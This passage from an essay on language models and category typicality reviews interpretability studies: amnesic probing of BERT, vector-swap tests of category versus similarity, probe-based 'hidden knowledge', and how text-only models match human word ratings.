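If x is (5, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then x · u is 3 and x′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u. The method then trains a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeats this until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Finally, BERT predicts words from the resulting vectors.

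Removing any directions could reduce accuracy, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the final layer of the standard BERT. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
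|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A classifier could easily recover where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. The information was present, but BERT apparently did not use it at this point in the model. BERT may have used it earlier, since removing it from some middle layers lowered accuracy when the word was hidden. Across the six properties, classifier accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal harmed predictions, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

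The result for parts of speech is the clearest evidence that BERT uses the information a probe finds. Removing information about the 12 classes lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions, and accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct class and retrained its final step. The effect varied by class. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

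"Amnesic Probing" concludes that BERT uses grammatical role. This is hard to accept because the method removed 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage. When the word was hidden, BERT's accuracy at predicting it was 4.67% after both kinds of removal.

The same test on categories would remove the information that separates birds from other animals and check whether BERT still predicts "can fly" for robins. However, the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may recover the category from the information that is left. It may also remove information about traits that birds tend to have, such as feathers, and then worse predictions wouldn't show that the category itself mattered. Harding's requirement that all other properties stay the same is meant to exclude this, but no experiment can check every other property.

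### Category or similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran a causal test on categories. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" A model could answer from the fact that robins are birds, or from how similar robins are to birds in general. Similarity affects people's inferences. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

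The data covered 44 categories and 1,281 exemplars. For each category, half of the pairs contained a true member and half a non-member, and the non-members included both similar and dissimilar things. One measure of similarity was based on people picking the odd one out of three objects, such as crow, sparrow and ship. By this measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to the average bird than a penguin is (0.82), so answering by similarity can give different results from answering by category membership.

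The four instruction-trained models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Their preference for "Yes" also had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with similarity based on people's choices. Category membership explains part of this correlation, because members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are. But even among members, the models on average favored "Yes" more strongly for the more similar ones.

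Rodriguez and colleagues swapped parts of the models' internal vectors to find where the models used category membership. For example, the answer to one question about birds and orchids is "No", and the answer to another about birds and robins is "Yes". A training procedure searches for a part of the vector that encodes whether the second item is a kind of the first. If the procedure has found the right part, copying it from the robin question's vector into the orchid question's vector should change the model's answer about orchids to "Yes".

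The swap worked best in the middle layers, around the last token of the exemplar. A control used the same procedure, but trained it to make the models answer with two arbitrary words, "chart" and "view". The control always did worse, so the procedure could not simply make the models give whatever answer it was trained to produce.

They then tested the swap only on hard pairs, meaning dissimilar members and similar non-members. The table uses the similarity measure based on people's choices.

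| Model | Right answers without a swap | Successful swaps, all kinds of pairs | Successful swaps, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral, 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop that category and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models. The first two columns support a more cautious reading, because swaps succeeded about as often as the models were right without them. The models probably made more mistakes on the hard pairs too, in which case the drop would show that similarity affects the answers, but not that category and similarity are impossible to separate in the vectors. Comparing the last column with the models' own accuracy on the hard pairs would help settle this.

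The drop was only 3 to 5 points with the other similarity measure, which was built from a language model's vectors for word senses. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the similarity measure.

These results are more informative about typicality than another correlation with Rosch's ratings would be. On one common account, a bird is typical if it is close to the average bird, and something like this closeness affected what the models inferred about new properties. However, the study didn't use typicality ratings, and it swapped category membership rather than typicality. A direct test would change the vectors to make a penguin more or less typical while keeping it a bird.

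### Answers that a model doesn't give

A model can also hold information that its answers don't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. It had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs. The table shows K for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

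| Way of scoring an answer | K |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing it | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2/8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether it is correct | 5/8 |
| Linear classifier on the model's internal vectors | 8/8 |

A researcher who looked only at the probability of each answer would conclude that Gemma has little knowledge of who makes the bus, but the classifier ranked all the answers correctly.

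The full study covered about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifier had a higher average K than the three other scores for every model and type of question. Its advantage over the best of them averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The score based on asking whether an answer was true always did better than the two production scores, much as direct questions about poodles and mammals did better than completions.

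For about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

Gekhman and colleagues chose the classifier's layer using separate questions, so that choice can't explain the classifier's advantage. But the classifier was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions, while the other scores involved no training, which may explain part of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues call the result "hidden knowledge", which in the terms used here means presence without full report. The classifier's success in picking the right answer doesn't show that the model uses the same information anywhere.

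No one has shown that knowledge of typicality is hidden in this way, and what holds for facts with one right answer may not hold for graded judgments. But the study makes it risky to infer from poor ratings or improbable completions that a model has no more accurate internal knowledge of typicality.

### What text can teach

The first premise of the pessimistic argument concerned what a model can learn from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0. Some ratings measured a word's emotional tone, how concrete it is or how easy it is to imagine. Others measured how much people experience the thing it refers to through each of six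 senses, or through actions with five parts of the body.

Agreement was highest for the first group and generally lowest for actions. For emotional tone, GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people, although its training data was mainly text. Xu and colleagues also measured each model's agreement with individual people and counted the cases in which it was not significantly lower than the agreement between two people.

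| Kind of rating | Cases that met the human standard |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 |

All six cases in the last two rows came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. Compared with GPT-3.5, it improved most on ratings closely linked to vision, and the strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. When Gemini was compared with PaLM 2, the figure was 26%. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the models also differ in ways the companies haven't disclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

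All of these results come from direct questions, so they concern what the models report. People and models were also asked different questions. Human raters said how much they themselves experience something by smelling it or by moving their hands. The models replied that they have no body, so Xu and colleagues asked them how much "human beings" experience it, which made their answers predictions about people.

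Another result from the same study suggests that the choice of question matters. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things through the hand and arm correlated at 0.66 with human ratings. On a separate set of norms about grasping, the correlation was 0.88. The two sets measure different properties, since human ratings on them correlate at only 0.55, but the second result makes it hard to say that GPT-4 had learned little about what people do with their hands.

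The study didn't measure typicality, but its results for emotional tone show that a model trained mainly on text can come close to some human ratings. This is evidence against the general claim that text can't teach graded judgments. If people judge how typical a bird is partly by how it looks and moves, text may still teach less about typicality than about emotional tone. Testing this would require both typicality ratings from models trained only on text and probes of those models' vectors, because the vectors could contain information about typicality that the ratings don't reflect.
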